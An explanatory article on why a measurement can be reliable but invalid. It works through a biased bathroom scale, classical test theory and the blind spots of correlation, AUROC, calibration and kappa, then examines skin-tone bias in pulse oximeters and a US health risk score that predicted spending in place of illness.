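# Why a system can be consistently wrong: reliability without validity in measurement and prediction

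## Reliability, validity and the error that repetition cannot show

Reliability and validity are the two main standards by which psychologists, teachers, physicians and statisticians judge a measurement. Reliability is the degree to which a procedure gives the same result when repeated on the same thing. Validity is the degree to which a result supports the way people interpret and use it. A spelling test whose scores barely change from Monday to Tuesday is reliable, but that stability does not show whether the scores are a valid guide to how well a child writes.

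A measurement can be reliable without being valid because repetition does not expose every kind of error. Averaging repeated results reduces random error, which varies from one repetition to the next, but not systematic error, which recurs in the same direction under the same conditions. The distinction is at least a century old in education. Schools had long relied on written examinations and teachers' estimates, both known for large errors, and reformers proposed standardized tests as the solution. Monroe (1923), in *The Constant and Variable Errors of Educational Measurements*, told users of the new tests that these also had errors that were far from negligible.

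The terms differ between fields. Metrologists, who study measurement in the physical sciences, use "precision" for roughly what psychologists call reliability, and "trueness" for freedom from systematic error. Engineers use "reliability" to mean the probability that a device will run for a stated time without failing. To an engineer, a bathroom scale that has worked for twenty years is reliable whatever number it shows. A psychologist would call the scale reliable if its readings were consistent, even if they were wrong.

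### A scale that reads 3 kg too heavy

Suppose a bathroom scale reads 3 kg too heavy on average, and its readings scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 0.5 kg. A person who weighs 70 kg steps on it several times and sees numbers like 72.6, 73.4 and 73.1. Each reading has three parts:

reading = true weight + b + e

Here b is the constant offset, or bias, of 3 kg, and e is the random part, which averages zero and has a variance of 0.5² = 0.25. Statisticians often sum up the total error as the mean squared error, the average squared distance between the reading and the truth. That distance is b + e, and its square is b² + 2be + e². Since e averages zero, the middle term drops out:

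mean squared error = bias² + variance = 9 + 0.25 = 9.25

If the person averages 100 readings whose random errors are independent, the variance of the average is 0.25 / 100 = 0.0025. The bias is still 3 kg, so the mean squared error is 9.0025. Averaging has reduced the variance by 99% but the mean squared error by less than 3%.

The average of 100 readings has a standard deviation of only 0.05 kg, so the usual 95% interval runs from about 72.9 to 73.1 kg. The true weight lies far outside this interval, and more readings will only narrow it around the wrong weight.

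Cleverer analysis of the same readings would not help either. A 73 kg person on a correctly zeroed scale with the same scatter would produce exactly the same distribution of readings, so the readings alone cannot show whether the person is heavier or the scale reads heavy. The user needs a reference standard, which is a separate and more trustworthy measurement. A dumbbell known to weigh 20 kg would provide one, and the faulty scale would show it as about 23 kg. A second bathroom scale will do only if it does not share the fault, because two scales from the same badly zeroed batch will agree closely even though both are wrong.

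Whether an error is random or systematic also depends on the situation. Suppose a factory makes scales that each have a fixed offset, some high and some low, with an average of zero. A family that owns one scale gets a constant error. A survey team that uses a different scale in each of a thousand homes gets an error that varies from home to home and largely averages out. *Parallel universes and parallel measures* (2010) argues that, in testing generally, what counts as error and what counts as systematic variation depends on the circumstances of the exercise.

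A systematic error does not spoil every use of a measurement. A dieter who goes from 73 to 71 on the faulty scale has still lost about 2 kg, because the offset cancels when one reading is subtracted from the other. But a nurse who uses the same scale to calculate a drug dose gets the wrong dose.

### How a stable error becomes part of the "true score"

Classical test theory, the oldest mathematical account of reliability and still a standard one, starts from a short equation:

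observed score = true score + error

In classical test theory, a person's true score is the average score they would get if the testing could be repeated forever. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (Lee and Harris, 2025) defines it as the expected value of the observed scores over replications of the procedure. It contrasts this with the "platonic" view, which the theory rules out, that the true score is the real amount of whatever the test is intended to assess. Most newcomers understand the term in the platonic sense. Error is a single score minus the long-run average, so errors average zero by definition, and this is no evidence that the instrument is unbiased.

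The bathroom scale's readings for a 70 kg person average 73 kg in the long run, so that person's true score is 73 kg. A reading of 73.4 kg therefore has an error of 0.4 kg, and the error term does not include the scale's 3 kg bias. A wrong answer key has the same effect in an examination. A candidate who knows the right answer loses the mark every time anyone scores the paper, so the loss becomes part of that candidate's true score.

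One of the earliest proposals in the field has the same consequence. In 1888 the economist Francis Edgeworth suggested applying the astronomers' theory of errors to student essays. He treated the mean judgement of competent critics as the true judgement and departures from it as errors. If every competent critic overrates Latin quotations, each quotation raises an essay's true score, and a critic who doesn't overrate them counts as in error.

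Reliability, in this theory, is a ratio:

reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

Reliability is a ratio that runs from 0 to 1. Since nobody can observe true scores, testers estimate the ratio from repeated runs. Suppose two runs share the same true scores and have independent errors of equal size. The covariance between the runs then equals the variance of the true scores, and the correlation between them equals the reliability. Whatever the two runs have in common goes into the numerator, whether or not it is relevant to the test's purpose.

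The tester's setup determines what the runs have in common. Test-retest reliability compares separate runs of the same procedure, inter-rater agreement compares different raters on the same items, and coefficient alpha uses the parts of one test from a single sitting. Lee and Harris stress that no definition of a replication is universally correct. In their example, an investigator wants to know how stable the ranking of applicants to a degree programme would be with different questions and possibly on a different day. The investigator reports coefficient alpha from one sitting. Because every applicant was tested on only one day, the effect of having a good or bad day counts as part of the true score, and the coefficient is probably too high.

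*Parallel universes and parallel measures* discusses bias in item response theory, a family of models that places each person at a point on an unobserved scale of proficiency. It states that bias in the estimates can lower validity but does not affect reliability. If the variance of that bias enters a reliability coefficient at all, it counts as true-score variance and raises the coefficient. An error that differs between people but stays the same for each person therefore makes a test look more reliable. Part of the confusion comes from different uses of the word "error". The 1999 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the American testing profession's joint rulebook, treated measurement error solely as random fluctuation, while the paper points out that wider usage includes bias.

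The endless replications are imaginary for people, because anyone who takes the same test twice remembers some of it. Test theorists therefore imagined a Mr. Brown who answers one question over and over and has his brain washed after each reply. A computer program can actually be run again from the same starting state, so its test-retest reliability is easy to measure. A program with no random element gives the same output every time, so its reliability is perfect, but this is no evidence that the output is right.

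### Reliable variance from the wrong source

A finer split of the score shows how far reliability and validity can separate:

score = target + stable irrelevant trait + noise

The target is the construct, which is what we want to measure but cannot observe directly. Suppose it is knowledge of history, and the exam consists of questions on long printed passages, so fast readers do better than slow readers who know just as much history. Reading speed is then the stable irrelevant trait. Assume that the three parts are uncorrelated and that their variances across pupils are 20 for history, 70 for reading speed and 10 for noise, for a total of 100.

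When the pupils sit the test again, their knowledge and reading speed are unchanged and only the noise differs. The reliability is therefore (20 + 70) / 100 = 0.90, which testers commonly accept for important decisions about individuals. The score's correlation with the target is much lower because the two share only the history part. Their covariance is 20, so the correlation is 20 / √(100 × 20) = √0.20, or about 0.45. Differences in historical knowledge account for one fifth of the variance in scores.

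Suppose the examiners are also lenient and give every pupil 15 extra points. Adding a constant does not change the variances or covariances, so the reliability stays at 0.90 and the correlation at 0.45, even though every score is now too high.

The next table compares this examination with some alternatives. One averages 100 sittings of the same paper. The others replace the long passages with short ones that any pupil can read in time, so reading speed no longer matters.

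| Measure | Target variance | Irrelevant variance | Noise variance | Reliability | Correlation with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long passages, one sitting | 20 | 70 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Long passages, average of 100 sittings | 20 | 70 | 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.47 |
| Short passages, same noise | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Short passages, three times the noise | 20 | 0 | 30 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

A hundred sittings raise the reliability almost to 1 but hardly change the correlation with historical knowledge. Both papers with short passages are better tests of history than either version with long passages, but they have lower reliability, so a school that chose its examination by the reliability column would pick a worse test.

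Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, calls variation like the 70 units construct-irrelevant variance, and describes a test that has it as containing "excess reliable variance" from other constructs. In one of Messick's examples, the reading demands of a subject-knowledge test give poor readers and people with limited English scores that are too low for what they know. Scores can also be too high, as when some pupils already know the text in a reading comprehension test. Messick's other main threat to validity is construct underrepresentation, where a test leaves out part of what it should cover. A history paper with questions only on dates could be free of irrelevant variance and still have this fault.

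What counts as irrelevant depends on what the scores are for. Messick observes that if the only aim is to predict performance in work that requires reading, then reading skill does not contaminate the scores. The 70 units would then count as part of what the test is meant to measure, and the same test, with the same scores, would be a good one.

Repeating the examination lets researchers separate the noise from the combined 90, but not divide the 90 into its parts of 20 and 70. To do that, they have to measure history in another way or measure reading speed separately. Multitrait-multimethod comparison applies this idea by measuring several traits, each by several methods, and comparing the correlations.

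### The ceiling that reliability sets

Reliability does put a limit on one kind of validity, the correlation between a score and an outcome. Let a test score X consist of a true score T and an error, and let an outcome Y, such as later job performance, consist of a true score U and an error. Assume that the errors are uncorrelated with each other and with both true scores. Then all the covariance between X and Y comes from T and U:

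cov(X, Y) = cov(T, U) = corr(T, U) × sd(T) × sd(U)

To get the correlation of X and Y, divide by sd(X) × sd(Y). By the definition of reliability, sd(T) / sd(X) is the square root of the reliability of X, and likewise for Y. The result is

corr(X, Y) = corr(T, U) × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

No correlation is larger than 1, so the correlation between the test and the outcome cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability, even when the outcome record is free of noise. A test with a reliability of 0.49 can reach a correlation of 0.70 at most. The history examination has a reliability of 0.90, so its maximum is about 0.95, far above its actual correlation of 0.45. High reliability does not guarantee any minimum correlation. For example, shoe size can be measured very reliably but is useless as a test of honesty.

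The ceiling that reliability sets on the correlation between two measures holds only if their errors are unrelated. If a supervisor rates a worker's aptitude and performance on the same afternoon, the supervisor's mood affects both ratings. The errors are then correlated, and the observed correlation can exceed the ceiling. A very high correlation in such a case is a reason to suspect shared error.

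An unreliable measure can still give an accurate average if it is unbiased, so the rule often given in textbooks, that a measure must be reliable to be valid, is too strong for averages. The rule does hold for ranking individuals or deciding about one of them from a single score, as the ceiling on validity shows. Suppose a second bathroom scale has no bias but its readings have a standard deviation of 5 kg. The mean squared error of a single reading is 25, much worse than the 9.25 of the scale that reads heavy. Averaging three readings from each scale lowers the error to 8.3 for the noisy scale and 9.1 for the heavy one, and averaging 100 lowers it to 0.25 and 9.0025. If a health department weighed each of 10,000 residents once on the noisy scale, the scatter would add an error of only about 0.05 kg to the town's average weight, though a single reading would still be a poor basis for one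 patient's dose.

A reliability coefficient can be low even when the instrument is precise, because the ratio also depends on how much the people being measured differ. The first scale, for example, has the same scatter of 0.5 kg in any group. Among adults whose weights have a standard deviation of 15 kg, its reliability is 225 / 225.25, or 0.999. Among boxers in one weight class whose weights have a standard deviation of 0.5 kg, it is 0.25 / 0.50, or 0.50.

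### What correlation, AUROC, calibration and kappa leave out

People who evaluate predictive models and graders usually report a few summary statistics. Each statistic is unaffected by some kind of systematic error, so its value can be good even when that error is large.

Correlation does not change when every score moves by the same amount, as the lenient examiners showed, or when every score doubles. Two graders whose marks correlate perfectly can therefore differ by 20 points on every paper.

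The usual measure for models that predict whether something will happen is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It measures discrimination as the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The AUROC depends only on how the model ranks the cases. Suppose 1,000 patients have a true risk of 5% and another 1,000 a true risk of 10%, and 50 and 100 of them fall ill. A model that predicts these risks correctly has an AUROC of about 0.59. A model that predicts 10% and 20% ranks the patients in the same order, so it has the same AUROC. If a hospital treats everyone with a predicted risk of 10% or above, it will treat 1,000 patients using the correct model and all 2,000 using the distorted one.

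Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. A calibration check would catch that distortion, because only 10% of the patients given a 20% risk fell ill. But good calibration on average can hide errors in subgroups. Suppose a model gives a 20% risk to each of 2,000 patients, half from one clinic and half from another. At the first clinic 100 fall ill, and at the second 300. Overall, 400 of the 2,000 fall ill, which is exactly 20%, so the model passes the check. Yet its estimate is twice the actual risk at the first clinic and a third too low at the second. Checking each clinic separately would reveal both errors, provided that someone had recorded each patient's clinic and thought to make the comparison.

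AUROC and calibration share another limit because both compare predictions with a recorded outcome. That outcome may be a proxy, a quantity used in place of the construct, as when a health risk score predicts spending instead of illness. If so, excellent results on both measures show only that the model predicts the proxy.

For raters who sort items into categories, the common statistic is Cohen's kappa. It starts from the share of items on which two raters agree and subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

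kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept the same overall rates but assigned categories independently. If two graders each pass 80% of essays, by chance both would pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both would fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance agreement is 68%. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. If each passed 95% and they still agreed on 90%, chance agreement would be 90.5%, and kappa would fall just below zero. The correction exposes raters who agree mostly because almost everything passes.

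Kappa measures how much two graders agree beyond chance, but not why they agree, so a shared bias raises it just as shared good judgement does. For example, two graders who both pass every essay over 500 words and fail the rest will have a kappa of 1, even though neither has judged the writing.

### The dispute over what validity is

Unlike reliability, which has a formula, validity has had several definitions, and specialists still disagree about what sort of thing it is. Hathcoat (2013), in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*, traces the argument from the 1920s, when Truman Kelley took the question to be "whether a test really measures what it purports to measure". In practice, test developers before the 1940s cared mostly about prediction, and a test generally counted as valid for any criterion it could predict.

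That approach assumes the criterion is correct. Hathcoat illustrates the problem with an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, in which someone sorts good apples from bad by colour. To find out whether colour works, the sorter needs another way to recognise a good apple, and that method needs checking too. The same regress applies to every reference standard, including the 20 kg dumbbell. People stop it by settling on a measurement they have independent reasons to trust, so the value of the check depends on how good those reasons are.

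Many psychological concepts, such as anxiety, have no obvious criterion to check a test against and no clear list of tasks to sample. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed construct validity for such cases in 1955. They argued that a construct gets its meaning from a network of lawful relations to other things. If theory holds that anxious people tend to be more depressed and to have lower self-esteem, then scores on an anxiety test should correlate positively with depression and negatively with self-esteem. Each predicted correlation that appears in the data lends some support to interpreting the scores as a measure of anxiety.

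Messick concluded more broadly that validity is a property of the meaning of test scores, not of the test, and that judging it includes considering the consequences of using the scores. The *Standards* similarly define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of scores for a proposed use. Shepard (2016) defends this definition for joining interpretation and use, arguing that a context of use shapes a test's design from the start, so validity research should ask whether the test is adequate for that purpose.

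In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) treat validity as a property of the test itself. They argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. Hathcoat contrasts this with the view in the *Standards*, in which validity comes in degrees and changes as evidence accumulates, whereas for Borsboom and colleagues a test is either valid or not, regardless of the evidence found so far. The causal definition is appealingly short and definite. Critics of the broader *Standards* view complain that it gives test developers little idea of where to begin or end the search for evidence. Correlation with the right variables is also not enough to show that a test measures an attribute, since a score can correlate with an attribute that plays no part in producing it.

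By the causal definition, the scale that reads 3 kg too heavy is a valid instrument for measuring weight, because weight exists and differences in weight cause differences in the readings. Its offset is a fault of some other kind. The definition in the *Standards* gives no single verdict, because "this person has lost 2 kg" is a sound interpretation of the readings and "this person weighs 73 kg" is not. The history examination is a harder case for the causal definition. Read literally, the conditions hold, because knowledge of history exists and causes some of the variation in scores, even though reading speed causes three and a half times as much.

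For instruments that people use to make decisions, the interpretation-and-use sense is therefore more practical, because it covers wrong offsets and wrong purposes as well as wrong causes. But as Borsboom and colleagues rightly stress, it carries the risk that an evaluator will collect supportive correlations without ever asking what makes the scores go up and down, which is usually the most informative question about a stable score. Bandalos (2018), in *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences*, reports that no definition of validity has the agreement of everyone in the debate. A joint committee is now revising the 2014 edition of the *Standards*, and AERA and NCME, two of the associations behind it, have asked their members for comments.

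## Pulse oximeters that read too high on darker skin

A pulse oximeter is a small clip, usually worn on a fingertip, that estimates oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin (the oxygen-carrying protein in red blood cells) that has oxygen bound to it. A laboratory instrument called a co-oximeter measures saturation directly in blood drawn from an artery. This arterial measurement is a reference standard for the clip, so subtracting it from a clip reading taken at the same moment gives the clip's error.

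Most patients never have the blood test. The puncture often hurts, and the sample gives the oxygen saturation at only one moment. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* (Putcha, Schichlein and colleagues, 2025) cites an emergency department study of patients with chronic lung disease in which only 1.1% had the test.

### How two colours of light become a percentage

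The clip shines red light (about 660 nanometres) and infrared light (about 940) into the finger, and a sensor measures what comes out. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs much more of the red light than haemoglobin with oxygen. At each heartbeat a little extra arterial blood enters the finger and the light at the sensor dips. For each colour the oximeter divides the dip by the average light level, and then it takes the ratio of the two results:

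R = (change in red / average red) / (change in infrared / average infrared)

R rises as the saturation falls. Dividing by the average should remove the effect of anything that does not pulse, including skin. If pigment blocks half of the red light, it halves both the dip and the average, so R stays the same.

Manufacturers find the conversion from R to a percentage by experiment. Volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen while researchers record R and take arterial samples. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, give the fitted curve in a simple form:

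reading = C1 − C2 × R

The two constants then go into the devices. For example, if C1 is 110 and C2 is 25, an R of 0.80 gives a reading of 90%.

According to Benner and colleagues, skin pigment does not cancel completely because each light-emitting diode gives out a band of wavelengths, typically more than 20 nanometres wide. Melanin, the skin's pigment, absorbs the shorter wavelengths in the band more strongly, so the red light that gets through dark skin is shifted towards the longer ones. At those wavelengths, the two forms of haemoglobin differ less in how much light they absorb. The dip shrinks relative to the average, so R falls and the reading rises. In the example, a fall in R from 0.80 to 0.76 would raise the reading from 90% to 91%. Putcha and colleagues compared dark and light patches of skin on the same Hampshire pigs and found that red light responded less to changes in saturation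 where the skin was dark.

A shift in R causes no error if the calibration curve accounts for it. But the same curve is used for everyone, and Benner and colleagues say that about 85% of the volunteers used to fit it are usually light-skinned. The constants suit that group, and people with darker skin get readings that are too high. Benner and colleagues argue that changing the mix of volunteers would not remove the error, because constants fitted mainly to dark skin would give light-skinned people readings that are too low. They propose using single-wavelength light instead. They estimate that it would cut missed cases of low oxygen by 83% in Black patients and 65% in white patients, but they made that estimate by fitting a straight line to two group averages and extending it to skin with no melanin.

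There is some evidence that calibrating oximeters on a more balanced sample reduces the error. The manufacturer Masimo calibrated its sensors on nearly equal numbers of dark- and light-skinned people. Barker and Wilson (2022), in *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, lowered the blood oxygen saturation of 75 healthy volunteers from 100% to 70% and found average errors of −0.20 points in Black subjects and −0.05 in white subjects. Both researchers are Masimo executives, however, and healthy volunteers in a laboratory are easier to measure than sick patients with poor circulation.

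### What the arterial samples showed

Researchers first reported the problem nearly 40 years ago, but it drew wide attention only in 2020, when Sjoding and colleagues published a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They used hospital records to compare oximeter readings with arterial measurements made within ten minutes of them. They looked for occult hypoxaemia (hidden low oxygen), defined as an arterial saturation below 88% when the oximeter showed 92 to 96%.

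At the University of Michigan Hospital, 88 of 749 such readings in Black patients (11.7%) missed low oxygen, compared with 99 of 2,778 in white patients (3.6%). In a second set of records from intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the rates were 17.0% and 6.2%. The AUROC for detecting an arterial saturation below 88% was 0.84 in Black patients and 0.89 in white patients. This difference looks much less alarming than the threefold difference in missed cases because the AUROC within each group is unaffected by any offset that all its members share.

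The letter relied on recorded race, a rough stand-in for skin colour. Later studies of records had the same weakness, and mostly also found more occult hypoxaemia in Black patients than in white patients, but with a smaller ratio between the two rates. In a study of 26,603 intensive care patients by Henry and colleagues, summarised in *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy*, occult hypoxaemia occurred in 6.2% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* reports corresponding rates of 9.6% and 5.8% in children.

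The best prospective evidence comes from England, where Martin, Doidge and colleagues studied 903 patients in 24 intensive care units (*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, 2026). They measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer, which records reflected light, and tested five fingertip models that the National Health Service had lent to people with COVID-19 at home. Across 11,018 pairs of measurements, all five gave higher readings on darker skin at the same arterial saturation. The average difference between typical dark and typical light skin ranged from 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points across models.

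Not every prospective study agrees. Martin and colleagues cite two earlier studies of about 400 patients each, one that found a larger bias on darker skin and one that found no effect. Both judged skin tone by eye or by other subjective means. Barros, Pinheiro and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit*, used instruments to measure the skin colour of 100 Brazilian patients. They detected no effect with any of three oximeters, though all three read too high on average. But only ten of the patients had skin in the darkest category. Based on skin colour on the back of the hand, two of the oximeters read an estimated 2 points or so higher at the dark end of the scale than at the light end, with 95% intervals nearly 6 points wide. Skin colour at the fingertip showed no such pattern. A study of this size could easily miss a bias like the one Martin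 and colleagues found.

*Impact of Skin Pigmentation on Pulse Oximetry Blood Oxygenation* pools many studies and reports an average overestimate of 0.70 points on light skin and 1.27 on dark skin. Most of this evidence fits a gap between light and dark skin of about 0.5 to 1.5 points, depending on the device.

### Why a second reading agrees with the first

Suppose a dark-skinned patient has an arterial saturation of 90% and the clip on their finger reads 2 points too high. The nurse sees 92, reattaches the clip and sees 92 again, or perhaps 91 or 93. The pigment, the light source and the constants C1 and C2 are the same each time, so every reading includes the 2-point error and comparing the readings doesn't reveal it. A second clip of the same model would probably repeat the error, because it has the same constants and kind of light source. Even a different brand is a weak check, since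 the five models in the English study came from four manufacturers and all erred in the same direction.

Repeated measurements do reveal part of the problem, because pigment also increases random error. In earlier work, Benner and colleagues measured R three times on each subject, and the three values varied more in people with darker skin.

One comparison with arterial blood also does not guarantee that later oximeter readings will be accurate. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study of US veterans' hospitals, found that even when the two measurements had recently matched, a later normal oximeter reading was more likely to miss low oxygen in Black patients than in white patients.

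Martin and colleagues advise clinicians to put more weight on trends than on single readings, particularly for patients with darker skin. This helps because a fixed offset does not affect a trend. But oximeters tend to read too high at low saturations and too low at high ones, so they also understate changes. Barros and colleagues estimated that a true fall of 1 point appeared as a fall of only 0.46 to 0.69 points on their three devices. A falling trend is a real warning, and the patient may be getting worse faster than the readings show.

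### How a biased oximeter passes its accuracy test

Regulators and standards bodies judge oximeters mainly by A_RMS, the accuracy root mean square. It is the square root of the mean squared error, so it combines bias and random scatter in one number.

In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended an A_RMS below 3 points for the common fingertip type. The FDA asked for at least ten test subjects, including at least two with dark skin, according to MedTech Dive.

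Suppose a manufacturer tests those ten people. The random error has a standard deviation of 2 points in everyone, and the average error is zero on light skin and 1.5 points on dark skin. The mean squared error is 4 for the eight light-skinned subjects and 1.5² + 4 = 6.25 for the two dark-skinned subjects. The average over all ten is 4.45, so the A_RMS is 2.11, well within the limit. Without the bias it would be 2.00. The two dark-skinned subjects would pass even if they were tested alone, with an A_RMS of 2.5.

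Martin and colleagues saw the same thing in real patients. The A_RMS mostly reflected scatter and showed no consistent pattern across skin tones. At high saturations, the devices read too low, so the upward shift on dark skin brought readings closer to the true values. The shift added to the error at low saturations, where the devices already read too high and a missed case matters most.

The harm was large because people act on thresholds. The English home-monitoring scheme told patients to seek medical help at 94% or below. When arterial saturation was 92% or lower, the worst of the five models showed more than 94% in 62.2% of readings on typical dark skin and 26.9% on typical light skin. False alarms were less common on dark skin.

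Benner and colleagues calculated how a small shift can have such an effect. They started from pooled estimates in which oximeters read 1.16 points too high on average for Black patients and 0.44 for white patients, with standard deviations of 4.48 and 3.80. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a patient with a reading of 94% has an arterial saturation below 88% with a probability of about 14% if Black and 7% if white. The difference in average error explains only part of this gap, because the figure for Black patients would still be about 10% if their errors had the same standard deviation as white patients' errors. Some of the extra scatter may also be systematic, since skin tone varies within each group and an error that is constant for each patient looks random across the group.

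### Delayed treatment and scores built on the readings

It is harder to show how the missed cases affected patients. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* also includes work by Fawzy and colleagues, who found that oximeters overestimated saturation in Asian, Black and Hispanic patients with COVID-19 compared with white patients, and linked this to delays in identifying who was eligible for treatment. Henry and colleagues found higher mortality among patients with occult hypoxaemia. This does not show that oximeter errors caused the extra deaths, since poor circulation accompanies severe illness and also makes the readings less accurate. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, calls the evidence on treatment suggestive but insufficient for firm conclusions.

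Oximeter readings also go into formal rules and scores. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, generally requires an arterial saturation of 88% or lower for home oxygen but, as Putcha and colleagues point out, accepts an oximeter reading as proof. A patient whose true saturation is 88% but whose oximeter shows 90% can therefore fail to qualify. Putcha and colleagues also describe the Pulmonary Embolism Severity Score, which doctors use for patients with a blood clot in the lung. Researchers validated it with arterial saturation, but common online calculators accept oximeter readings. The simplified version gives one point for a saturation below 90%, and a patient with no points counts as low-risk. A difference of one percentage point in the oximeter reading can therefore change a patient's risk category, and the original validation doesn't show how often this happens.

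Oximeter error may also distort scores for sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep. A common scoring rule counts a breathing disturbance only if saturation drops by at least 4%. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study in which Ali Azarbarzin and colleagues identified disturbances from airflow in two large cohorts, then checked how many met the oxygen rule. The share that met it was 21% lower in Black than in white participants in one cohort and 20% lower in the other. Scoring by heart rate showed no comparable gap. A constant offset in the readings could not produce this result, because it would not change the size of a drop. The gap could arise if oximeters understate changes in saturation on dark skin, as the pig experiment suggests they do.

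Predictive models trained on hospital records inherit the same error. If developers also use oximeter readings to define the outcome, such as "low oxygen within six hours", the error affects both the prediction and the outcome used to check it. The model can then have excellent discrimination and calibration while missing the same patients the oximeter misses. A model that predicts death has an outcome free of this error, but it can correct the readings only if its other data contain some information about skin tone.

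### The FDA's unfinished guidance

The FDA warned in 2021 that skin pigmentation, among other factors, could affect oximeter accuracy, and has since held two public advisory meetings. Its 2013 recommendations had limited effect. Sleep Review describes a Johns Hopkins-led analysis of the summaries that the FDA publishes when it clears a device. Only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any of 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour. Buyers have no way of knowing whether a company ran tests that its summary leaves out.

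On January 7, 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance. It recommends at least 150 participants, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups, and asks manufacturers to assess skin tone with both a colour chart and an instrument. Most importantly, it adds a limit on how much the average error may differ between skin tones, a difference that cannot be detected from A_RMS alone. Martin and colleagues give this limit as 1.5 points for the saturations they studied, and Barros and colleagues give it as 2.0. Under either limit, all five English home oximeters would have an acceptable average bias, including the one that missed 62% of low readings on dark skin. Martin and colleagues suggest that regulators consider stricter criteria. Michael Lipnick and other researchers, in a commentary summarised in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, call the draft a great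 step forward but warn of unintended consequences if the FDA does not refine it.

The draft is still not final, so the 2013 recommendations remain in place. The FDA listed it as "under construction" in its plans for fiscal 2026. In October 2026 the agency moved the final version to its second tier of priorities for fiscal 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The FDA will publish documents in that tier if resources permit.

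Manufacturers are already advertising how their oximeters perform across skin tones. The FDA expected some existing oximeters to meet the new criteria without substantial changes, and proposed an online list of those that passed its review (Undark, 2025). Medtronic has since promoted a newly cleared system as more consistent across skin tones. In July 2026 Philips won clearance for a sensor with an A_RMS of 1.6% "across diverse skin tones" (Pennic, 2026, *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*). That is well below the old limit of 3%, but if the figure combines all the test subjects, the average error could still differ by a full percentage point between light and dark skin. A hospital choosing a sensor would need the average error for each group.

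## A health risk score that predicted spending instead of illness

Researchers could measure the pulse oximeter's error because an arterial blood sample gives the true oxygen saturation. No laboratory test measures a person's overall need for health care, so anyone who wants to predict that need has to use a recorded quantity as a proxy. In a well-known American case, the makers of a risk score chose spending.

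Many US hospitals and insurers run care management programmes for patients with complex illnesses. Dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments make the programmes expensive, so they use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined how one of the most widely used products scored patients at a large academic hospital. The researchers had the software's inputs, training target and scores, and could compare the scores with the patients' later health. Outside researchers can rarely do this, because most such products are proprietary.

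### How the hospital used the score

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. The software predicted each patient's total medical costs for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims. The inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but not race.

The hospital in effect treated predicted cost as a measure of need. It automatically put patients forward for its programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who considered whether the programme would help them.

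Obermeyer and colleagues checked the scores against health by counting each patient's chronic conditions, such as diabetes or heart failure, in the year the scores were meant to predict. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

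Black patients were much sicker than white patients, with an average of 1.9 active conditions against 1.2. A headcount would not have revealed the problem, because Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so they seemed to be getting more than their share of places.

The researchers then simulated a selection without the health gap. They replaced white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the Black and white patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure doesn't forecast what a better score would achieve, because the simulation swapped patients in only one direction and used the illnesses they turned out to have during the year, which aren't known when a score is calculated.

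### An accurate forecast of cost

The developers built the score to predict cost, and it did so about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Checking calibration separately in each group showed almost no difference between them, because the recorded outcome, cost, was a distorted measure of illness.

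Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average. Less was spent on inpatient surgery and specialists, and more on emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, time off work, distrust of doctors and doctors' own prejudices. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Patients with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

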